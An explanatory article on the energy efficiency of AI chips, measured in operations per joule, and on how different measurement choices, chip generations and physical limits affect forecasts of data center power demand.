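# Energy efficiency of AI chips and forecasts of data center power demand

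## What operations per joule measures and why it has risen

A chip's energy efficiency is the number of calculations it performs per unit of electrical energy. For AI chips, which are processors used mainly to train and run AI models, engineers express it in floating-point operations per joule. The figure has been rising for as long as electronic computers have existed. The ENIAC, a room-sized machine that the US Army used from 1946 to calculate artillery tables, performed a few hundred calculations per second on 150 kilowatts, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). That is roughly one calculation for every 500 joules. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in late 2022, performs more than a trillion operations per joule.

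Forecasters of electricity demand follow operations per joule because computing in data centers is growing very fast, and rising efficiency offsets part of that growth's effect on demand.

### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) follows the common but easily confused convention of writing FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed. It also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

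A joule is a unit of energy. A watt is a unit of power, and equals one joule per second. Dividing a chip's speed by its power therefore cancels the seconds:

(FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

So "FLOP/s per watt" and "FLOP per joule" are the same quantity. For the H100, with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a power of 700 watts:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 J/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J

Turned upside down, one operation costs about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

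A data center's power, measured in megawatts, determines whether the site can get a grid connection, because the lines, transformers and power plants must be able to supply the highest draw. Energy is power multiplied by time. It determines the electricity bill and the emissions, and national statistics give it in terawatt-hours. A site that drew 100 megawatts continuously would use 0.88 terawatt-hours in a year, but few sites run that steadily. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research institute, forecasts peak power and notes that a data center with 100 megawatts of capacity will probably not consume that much around the clock. Dividing a year's terawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power, which is lower than the peak the grid has to supply.

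### What the 1.4 trillion assumes

Both numbers in the H100 calculation come from a specification sheet. The 700 watts is the chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling must be able to remove. The 989 trillion operations per second is its peak performance, the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were always busy. Real workloads reach only a share of that peak, called utilization, because the units spend time waiting for data. If the chip drew its full 700 watts at 40% utilization, it would deliver about 0.57 trillion operations per joule.

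Desislavov and colleagues divide peak performance by rated power, which they consider accurate enough for studying trends. That seems right if utilization stays roughly constant across chip generations. Google's chip designers use the same ratio in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), though they cite a recommendation to measure performance and power on production workloads instead.

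The peak also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Here are three of the H100's peaks, from the specifications that Nvidia publishes:

| Format and circuits | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Trillion FLOP per joule at 700 W |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 989 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1,979 | 2.8 |

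The same chip therefore performs 0.1 or 2.8 trillion operations per joule, depending on which row of the data sheet is used. The sheet also lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed when a model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. The ordinary ("dense") peak is half as large. A forecaster who compares the sparse figure for one chip with the dense figure for its predecessor will overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

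The chip's rated power also doesn't cover the whole site. IT power includes the rest of the computing equipment, such as servers and networking, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. The 100,000 H100s in Colossus, the Memphis data center of the AI company xAI, have a combined rated power of 70 megawatts, while EPRI puts the site's peak capacity at that stage at around 150 megawatts.

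Much of the concern about power centers on frontier training runs. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large quantities of data, and frontier runs are those that use the most computation at the time the model is released. EPRI mostly counts the top ten. EPRI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 1.4 trillion operations per joule, the chips alone would use 2.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 79 gigawatt-hours, at full utilization, and nearly 200 gigawatt-hours at 40% utilization.

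### Smaller transistors at lower voltage

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a transistor and the wire connected to it, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) times the square of the voltage. Lowering either one reduces the energy per operation, but the same percentage cut saves more when applied to voltage, because voltage is squared.

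The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how computers went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to single transistors and integrated circuits, with each change reducing the energy needed per function. In the 1980s chipmakers adopted CMOS, a type of circuit that draws significant power only while its output is changing. The council estimates that the move to CMOS reduced energy use by a factor of more than 30.

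Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM set out the theory of transistor shrinking in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If a designer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltages by the same factor κ, and raises the concentration of added impurities by κ, then capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared falls by κ², so the energy of each switch falls by κ³. They tested the rule by shrinking a real transistor's design fivefold. After they rescaled the voltages and currents by five, the small transistor's electrical behavior closely matched the large one's.

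According to the council, κ was typically 1.4 for a generation of chips. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same area (1.4² ≈ 2), and each switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does about 2.7 times as much switching per second. Each switch uses about 1/2.7 as much energy, so the chip's total power stays the same while its operations per joule nearly triple. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

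Actual chips did not follow the recipe exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and other engineers at Stanford, Intel and IBM, reports that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size, to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s. Because the energy of a switch varies with the square of voltage, that drop alone cut that energy about 15-fold. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than the theory allowed for, and power per unit of area rose 30-fold over the period instead of staying flat.

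### Smaller transistors without the voltage gain

Supply voltage then nearly stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but a little current still leaks through below it. This leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold, at a rate set by temperature, which does not shrink with the transistor. Dennard and colleagues had identified this in 1974 as the one part of the device's behavior that would not scale. By the early 2000s, leakage took up a sizable part of chips' power budgets, so designers had to stop lowering the threshold. With a fixed threshold, lowering the supply voltage mostly makes the chip slower. Horowitz and colleagues write that supply voltage has been "scaling slowly, if at all" from the 130-nanometer generation on.

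Shrinking transistors still saves energy, because smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance. But with the voltage fixed, a κ of 1.4 cuts the energy of a switch by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7. A chip with twice the transistors at the same clock speed now needs 1.4 times the power, which is one reason the rated power of chips has risen along with their efficiency. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 still lists better performance per watt as a benefit of moving to a newer manufacturing process.

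Shrinking the components of chips has improved the energy efficiency of wires less than that of transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note that the capacitance of a millimeter of wire hardly changes as the technology shrinks, while chips now contain kilometers of wire. They think wires probably now account for most of the power that chips dissipate. In their illustrative figures, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules and fetching one bit from memory uses about 5, so fetching a 16-bit number would take over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

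### Circuits for matrix multiplication

Specialized chips save so much energy because they reduce the work that surrounds each calculation. A general-purpose processor must fetch and decode instructions, find the numbers, move them to an arithmetic unit and store the result, and these steps use most of the energy. Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, which repeats the same simple step many times in an order known in advance. One instruction can therefore direct thousands of arithmetic units, and each number, once fetched, can be used in many multiplications.

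Google's 2017 TPU, for example, contains grids of 128 by 128 multipliers, each with an adder. Numbers enter at the edge and pass from one multiplier to the next, so a single fetch supplies a whole row or column, and each grid completes 32,768 operations per clock cycle. Nvidia's equivalent is the Tensor Core. According to preliminary figures in Nvidia's white paper, the H100 reaches 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its general-purpose circuits and 1,000 trillion on its Tensor Cores, about eight times as many under the same rated power.

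A grid of multipliers saves energy but is of little use for anything except matrix multiplication. Most of the saving comes only once, because little of the overhead of instructions is left to remove afterward, although later chips can use larger grids, as Google's have.

### Narrower number formats

The remaining source of improvement is using fewer bits per number. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, much as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. Halving the bits also halves the data the wires carry. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles peak performance at the same rated power, as the table above shows.

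AI models can use shorter number formats because they don't need much precision in any single number. Google's engineers found that range mattered more than precision, so they designed a 16-bit format that gives more bits to range and fewer to precision. However, an 8-bit operation is not equivalent to a 16-bit one. EPRI warns that switching to 8-bit training may not deliver the theoretical doubling in efficiency, because training may go less well or utilization may drop.

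The choice of number format can substantially change the measured efficiency gain. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak performance per rated watt rose about 30-fold between Google's 2017 TPU and Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, all after the end of Dennard scaling. That figure compares 8-bit operations on Ironwood with 16-bit operations on the older chip, which had no 8-bit mode. With 16-bit operations on both chips, the gain is about 15-fold, which is still large for eight years. The switch to 8-bit operations accounts for the remaining factor of two.

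### Koomey's law

The long-run trend is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who compiled data on computers going back to the ENIAC. He measured efficiency as computations per kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) with the machine running at full output. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, found that efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a rise of about 54% a year.

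That work did not examine the years after 2000 separately. Koomey later reanalyzed the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, or grew about 31% a year. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Newer data from the chipmaker AMD, covering 2008 to 2016, matches the slower rate almost exactly. Over a decade, efficiency rises about 76-fold at the faster rate and about 14-fold at the slower one.

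AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* gives a doubling time for operations per joule of 1.5 years before 2000 and 2.5 years by 2015, while Ho and colleagues give 1.5 and 2.7 years. The 2.7-year figure also comes from Koomey, who used it in a 2015 post on the article *Efficiency's brief reprieve*. The differences mostly matter little, since doubling times of 2.5 and 2.7 years correspond to efficiency gains of 32% and 29% a year.

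A more serious mistake would be to base forecasts for AI training chips on "typical-use" efficiency, which includes idling and sleep. Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger argued in Electronic Design in 2016 that this is the measure that matters for most computers, because they run at full output only 1–2% of the time. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook chips was doubling every 1.7 years, largely through better power management. An AI chip in a training cluster has little idle time in which to save energy, so the slower full-output trend is the relevant precedent.

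### From efficiency to power

Forecasters can use efficiency to convert computing speed into power. Dividing the desired speed, in FLOP/s, by efficiency, in FLOP per joule, gives power in watts. For example, a company might want a peak capacity of 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is about a million H100-equivalents, a unit analysts often use to count computing capacity. At 1.4 trillion operations per joule, the chips need about 0.7 gigawatts.

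Suppose that in five years the company wants ten times the capacity, all of it on the newest chips. EPRI puts the historical improvement in AI chip efficiency at 26% to 40% a year; the upper figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At 26%, efficiency rises 3.2-fold in five years and the chips need 2.2 gigawatts, while at 40% it rises 5.4-fold and they need 1.3 gigawatts. The difference is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

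## Measuring the yearly rate of improvement

The 26% and 40% that EPRI quotes both come from Epoch AI, and both are reasonable for what they measure. They differ because Epoch AI looked at different chips for each and counted operations in different number formats.

The calculation itself is simple. If efficiency rises from E₁ to E₂ over t years, the yearly rate of improvement is

r = (E₂ ÷ E₁)^(1/t) − 1

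When they have data for more than two chips, analysts usually plot the logarithm of efficiency against release date and calculate the yearly rate from the slope of the best-fitting line. Some instead publish a doubling time of T years, which converts to a yearly rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. Others publish the yearly percentage fall in energy per operation, which is smaller than the equivalent percentage rise in operations per joule. If energy per operation falls 31% a year, operations per joule rise 45% a year, because 1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45.

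### Choices that change the answer

Forecasters must decide which chips to count. A large sample gives a narrow margin of error but includes many chips that no one would use for a frontier training run. A sample of leading chips is closer to what a new data center will install but may include fewer than ten chips. The most efficient chip is also not always the one used to train frontier models. In October 2024, Meta's in-house MTIA chip reached up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 50% more than the H100, but xAI trained Grok 3 on H100s.

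The choice of number format probably affects the measured rate most. With a fixed format, the rate reflects improvements in circuits and manufacturing. If the analyst instead uses the narrowest format each chip supports, the rate also includes a jump whenever a manufacturer adds a narrower one. Either method is fine as long as the forecast of computing growth counts operations the same way.

Most analysts use rated power because manufacturers publish it for nearly every chip. Measurements are scarcer, but they show how much power a chip draws while doing real work.

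Finally, the analyst can study single chips or whole systems. Operators keep installing a chip for some time after its release, so systems lag behind the newest hardware. Systems also use power for servers and cooling, although this does not affect the growth rate if it stays a constant share of the total.

### The published estimates

The lower figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Hobbhahn et al., 2023), which covers chips used in notable machine learning experiments. The higher figure is from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). For whole systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 57 machines that each ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened. It divides each machine's peak performance by the power of its entire facility.

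Two less well-known series are useful for comparison. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on whether storing AI-generated content is cheaper than regenerating it, tracks Nvidia's data center chips from the P100 to the B200. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) follows the Green500, which ranks scientific supercomputers by efficiency on a standard benchmark.

| Source | Sample | Operations | Power | Rise per year |
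|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | Rated, chip | 26% (23–29%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | 16-bit | Rated, chip | 40% (30–60%) |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Peak, whole facility | 34% (25–43%) |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data center chips, 2016–2024 | 16-bit | Rated, chip | 45% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Same chips | Narrowest format | Rated, chip | 72% |
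| *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* | Most efficient supercomputer, 2013–2023 | 64-bit | Measured, system | 31% |

EPRI attributes the gap between 26% and 40% to the choice of chips. It considers the lower figure statistically more robust and the higher one more representative of the chips that AI companies buy. That is probably part of the explanation, but the estimates also use different number formats. The 2023 estimate uses 32-bit operations on general-purpose circuits, so it leaves out matrix circuits and narrower formats, where AI chips have gained most. By that measure, the most efficient chip in the sample was Nvidia's L40, at 0.30 trillion operations per joule, about three times the H100's figure. The same study found that graphics chips in general improved by about 29% a year on 32-bit operations, slightly faster than AI chips, so choosing AI chips does not by itself raise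 the rate.

It is unclear when the sample behind the 40% figure begins. EPRI's text describes nine widely used chips "since 2019", but a caption dates the trend from 2016. The start year could make a large difference to the yearly rate. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years, or 82% a year, and 2.9-fold in the next four, or 31% a year. Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits in 2017, after the P100, so a trend that starts in 2016 includes the one-time gain from them.

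EPRI's forecast uses 33% a year, the average of 26% and 40%, as its low case. The high case adds a doubling over five years from a switch to 8-bit training, which raises the rate to about 52%. The 33% averages a 32-bit trend and a 16-bit trend, so it doesn't describe improvement at either precision, but it is very close to the 34% that Pilz and colleagues found for whole systems.

### Google's TPUs

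Google has published comparable figures for five generations of its training chips, which makes them a good test of how much the method matters. Jouppi and colleagues give peak performance per rated watt relative to the 2017 chip:

| Chip | Year | Relative efficiency | Rise per year since previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 80% |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 40% |
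| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 3% |
| Ironwood, 8-bit | 2025 | 29.3 | 137% |
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 2025 | 14.7 | 68% |

A 29.3-fold rise over eight years equals 53% a year (29.3^(1/8) − 1). Without the switch to 8-bit operations, the rise is 14.7-fold, or 40% a year, so the change of number format alone adds 13 percentage points to the estimate.

The choice of start and end years matters almost as much. Efficiency hardly rose between TPU v4 and v5p, then nearly tripled with Ironwood even at 16 bits. The yearly rate is therefore 49% from 2017 to 2021, 32% from 2017 to 2023, and 31% from 2021 to 2025. A line fitted through all five chips at 16 bits rises 35% a year. This is probably the fairest summary because it doesn't depend only on the first and last chips, though five points are still very few.

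### Nvidia's chips from 2022 to 2026

The B200, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, performs 2.27 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. Its rated power is 1,000 watts, 1.43 times the H100's, so its efficiency is 2.27 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.59 times as high. The two chips came out about two years apart, so the yearly rise is √1.59 − 1, or 26%. EPRI gives a total rise of 62% and a yearly rise of 27%, slightly more than its inputs imply.

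Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. Nvidia lists its dense peaks as 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits. The company's specification table has no rated power for the chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts it at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. With that figure, the three generations compare as follows, in trillions of operations per joule:

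| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200. Nvidia seems to have put nearly all the improvement into narrower formats, where efficiency slightly more than doubled. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency improved by 12% a year at 16 bits and 36% a year at 8 bits. Comparing each chip's narrowest format, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 on Rubin, gives 62% a year. The trend in 16-bit efficiency was a sensible guide to Nvidia's chips until 2024, but it is now a poor guide to what they can do in the formats Nvidia is designing for. The usefulness of the 4-bit figure depends on how much of training can move to 4-bit numbers.

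Rubin's rated power is the least certain figure here. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a less reliable source, lists a second operating mode at about 2.3 kilowatts, which would reduce every Rubin figure in the table by a fifth. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip for everything in the building, which is more consistent with the lower rating.

Sparse figures can again distort the comparison for this generation. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, which a footnote marks as sparse. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the B200's dense 4-bit peak as 9,000 trillion. Dividing the first number by the second and adjusting for power suggests a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency, or 76% a year, while using dense figures for both chips gives 2.2-fold, or 47% a year. Even comparing sparse figures for both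 chips would be relevant only if the models could take advantage of sparsity.

### The rate implied by new data centers

Another approach is to look at the data centers companies have built. A site's efficiency is its computing capacity divided by its power, so if capacity grows faster than power, the difference is due to better chips.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September 2026, it reported that the record for power at a single site, counting only the computing equipment, had grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The ratio of record computing capacity to record power therefore grew about 43% a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43).

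This is close to the 40% for leading chips, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, for most sites, Epoch AI estimated computing capacity by multiplying the site's power by the efficiency of the chips its owner probably uses. Dividing that capacity by power partly recovers the efficiency they assumed. The samples are also tiny, with ten records for computing and six for power. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, growth in computing ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year and growth in power from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold.

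xAI's two Memphis-area sites avoid some of the circularity, because the company disclosed which chips they contain and how many. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026, has about 1,160. Counting from the opening of Colossus 1, the rise is 30% a year. However, xAI doubled that site in February 2025 with chips of the same generation, and counting from then gives 42%.

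All of these figures use 8-bit operations. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The choice of precision made little difference for the B200, which is about 2.3 times an H100 at either 8 or 16 bits, but it matters for Rubin, which is 8.8 times an H100 at 8 bits and 4.0 times at 16. As sites install more Rubin chips, recorded computing capacity will grow faster in H100-equivalents than in 16-bit operations, and so will the efficiency that analysts infer from it.

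### Peak and achieved performance

Except for the Green500 series, the estimates above use peak performance, so they reflect gains in achieved efficiency only if utilization stays constant. Epoch AI cites utilization of 20–70% in training, while EPRI gives a typical range of 30–40%. If peak efficiency rose 40% a year while utilization fell from 40% to 30% over five years, achieved efficiency would rise 32% a year.

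Epoch AI found that the speed at which chips read from memory doubled about every four years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Arithmetic units should therefore spend more time waiting for data, unless programmers find ways to reuse each number they load more often.

Google's emissions data suggest that this has not been a serious problem so far. Jouppi and colleagues report electricity emissions per operation the chips actually performed, rather than per operation they could have performed. Before credit for clean energy purchases, these were 793 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations for TPU v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. If Google assumed equally clean electricity for all three, achieved efficiency rose 4.1-fold between 2021 and 2025, or 42% a year. Peak efficiency over the same years rose 31% a year at 16 bits, or 56% a year if Ironwood's operations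 are 8-bit. The achieved rate falls between the two, as it would if Google had moved part of its work to 8 bits.

The efficiency of the best Green500 system, also measured on real calculations, rose 31% a year. Scientific supercomputers need 64-bit precision, so none of this gain came from lower-precision number formats.

### Energy per task

Marketing and some research report much larger improvements, usually because they measure something other than operations. Nvidia has said that the B200 is 25 times as efficient as the H100 for certain inference workloads (running a finished model). EPRI replies that chips should be compared on peak performance for training, because developers heavily optimize large training runs. By that measure, the B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

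Nvidia claims that Rubin handles up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as its previous system. That figure is a maximum, for one particular model and length of text, so other workloads will gain less. Rubin's peak 4-bit computing speed per watt is only 2.2 times the B200's. Its memory is 2.4 times as fast, but only about a third faster per watt. The rest of the claimed gain must come from faster links between chips, better software and the choice of workload.

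Inference has improved faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both measures cover the same chips drawing the same power, so the growth factor for agent capacity per watt was about 1.8 times that for 8-bit operations per watt.

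The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year-long comparison in which software optimizations alone lowered energy use while the model and hardware stayed the same. Models also improve. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured the joules that combinations of model and chip used to answer chat and reasoning questions between April 2024 and August 2025. Later combinations tended to give better answers for less energy. Because both the models and the chips changed, that trend can't be used to estimate chip efficiency.

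In training, better methods save more energy than better chips do. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train a language model to the same result to a third each year. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the energy needed for a fixed result would fall by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 annually.

Using that 4.2 in a forecast that starts from the growth of computation would count the savings from better methods twice. The computation used to train frontier models has also grown about 4.2-fold a year, but that figure measures the operations developers actually performed, so it already reflects any such savings. Dividing that growth by 4.2 would predict that the power demand of frontier training stays flat, whereas EPRI estimates that it has more than doubled every year since 2018.

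## How long the improvement can continue

Extending a trend of 26% or 40% a year to 2030 or 2040 assumes that chips can still improve that much. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but the transistors and wires of conventional chips need considerably more. The best-known estimate is that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, with a wide margin of error.

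### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

One joule of energy can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, the figure that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses. An arithmetic operation erases several bits because it turns two numbers into one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a limit of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The H100's peak efficiency for 8-bit operations is about ten million times lower.

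A transistor could not work reliably close to the Landauer limit. It holds a bit behind an energy barrier, which electrons sometimes cross because of random thermal motion. In the simplest model, a barrier of n × kT ln 2 fails with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. At the Landauer limit (n = 1), the bit is wrong half the time. At n = 10 it fails about once in a thousand switches, and at n = 100 about once in 10³⁰.

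The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Limiting errors to one a year would then require about 90 times the Landauer minimum energy per switch. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that reliable switching needs 10 to 100 times the minimum.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

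The estimate applies to digital CMOS chips that turn the energy of every switching event into heat. It is based on 4-bit operations and adds the energy used to switch transistors to the energy used to charge wires.

The energy that transistors use per operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. Ho and colleagues assume 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Present-day logic gates take at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch. The lower number of switches is for a bare 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. The upper number assumes that they all switch and adds a tenfold overhead for control circuits, about the overhead that Ho and colleagues infer for the H100.

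- Best case: 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J × 30 = 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule
- Worst case: 10⁻¹⁸ J × 3,000 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ J, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule

The energy for charging and discharging wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

with these inputs:

| Input | Chips of 2023 | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| C, capacitance per meter of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| L, average length of a wire | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
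| N, wires charged per operation | | 30 to 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

N has the same range as the number of switches because each switch charges at least one wire. Multiplying out the extremes gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The paper gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but the upper end looks like a misprint, since its discussion of leakage puts the best case for wires at about 10¹⁹.

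Leakage matters little. Eighty billion of the older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts. The same number of modern transistors, whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it, would leak about 0.01 watts, and Ho and colleagues expect that to fall to between 4 and 24 millionths of a watt. A chip as fast as the H100 that performed 10¹⁶ operations per joule would use about 0.1 watts for computing, thousands of times the leakage they expect. This holds only if designers can lower the supply voltage without letting leakage rise again.

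The estimate combines the two energy requirements by drawing random values from each range, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely and allowing for correlations between the inputs. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. On the assumption that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

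At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires impose almost the same limit, 1.9 × 10¹⁶ and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. But the worst case for wires is 14 times lower than for transistors, so wires set the limit in most of the pessimistic outcomes. Wires also seem more likely to be the constraint in practice, because their favorable cases need supply voltages near 0.1 volts. Research that Ho and colleagues cite found that circuits used the least energy at around 0.2 volts, and other work puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

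The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap is even more pessimistic. It projects no fall in capacitance per meter over 15 years, a voltage of 0.6 volts, and only slightly smaller transistors by 2037. Putting those values into the wire formula with 300 wires per operation gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, 12 times the peak efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin.

The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, which gives the paper's summary range of 50- to 1,000-fold. Two standard deviations would run from about 8-fold to 5,000-fold.

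The comparison with existing chips also adds some uncertainty, because Nvidia's chips have not followed the square rule. The rule predicts that efficiency rises 16-fold from 16 bits to 4, but it rises 4-fold on the B200 and about 9-fold on Rubin. The remaining room for improvement over Rubin is about 130-fold at 16 bits and 240-fold at 4 bits.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, although their 16-bit efficiency ceiling works out to about 3.4 femtojoules per operation. Rubin's 4-bit peak already corresponds to about 52 femtojoules per operation, so 100 femtojoules cannot be a floor for every number format. Ho and colleagues call their own work a first pass and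 name wire dimensions, low supply voltages and correlations between inputs as its weak points.

### Years remaining

At a constant yearly rate r, a total gain of G takes ln G ÷ ln(1 + r) years. Counting from 2023:

| Total gain | At 40% a year | At 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 12 years (2035) | 17 years (2040) |
| 200-fold | 16 years (2039) | 23 years (2046) |
| 1,000-fold | 21 years (2044) | 30 years (2053) |

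EPRI does the same calculation for a 50-fold gain and finds that it would take 10 years if efficiency improved by 50% a year, or 15 years at 30%. It concludes that the ceiling doesn't matter for forecasts to 2030. It adds that gains could slow before they stop, as the gains described by Koomey's law did after 2000.

Improvement will probably slow before it reaches the ceiling because the inputs will not all improve together. Capacitance per meter stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between wires could cut it by a factor of four at most, and the materials that insulate best are often too brittle for chip manufacturing. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Once one input stops improving, the others have to improve faster to maintain the overall rate.

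*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, includes a simple rule for this kind of slowdown. It applies the rule to computation per dollar, but the same rule can be used for energy. The growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale:

growth rate = initial rate × (ln ceiling − ln current level) ÷ (ln ceiling − ln starting level)

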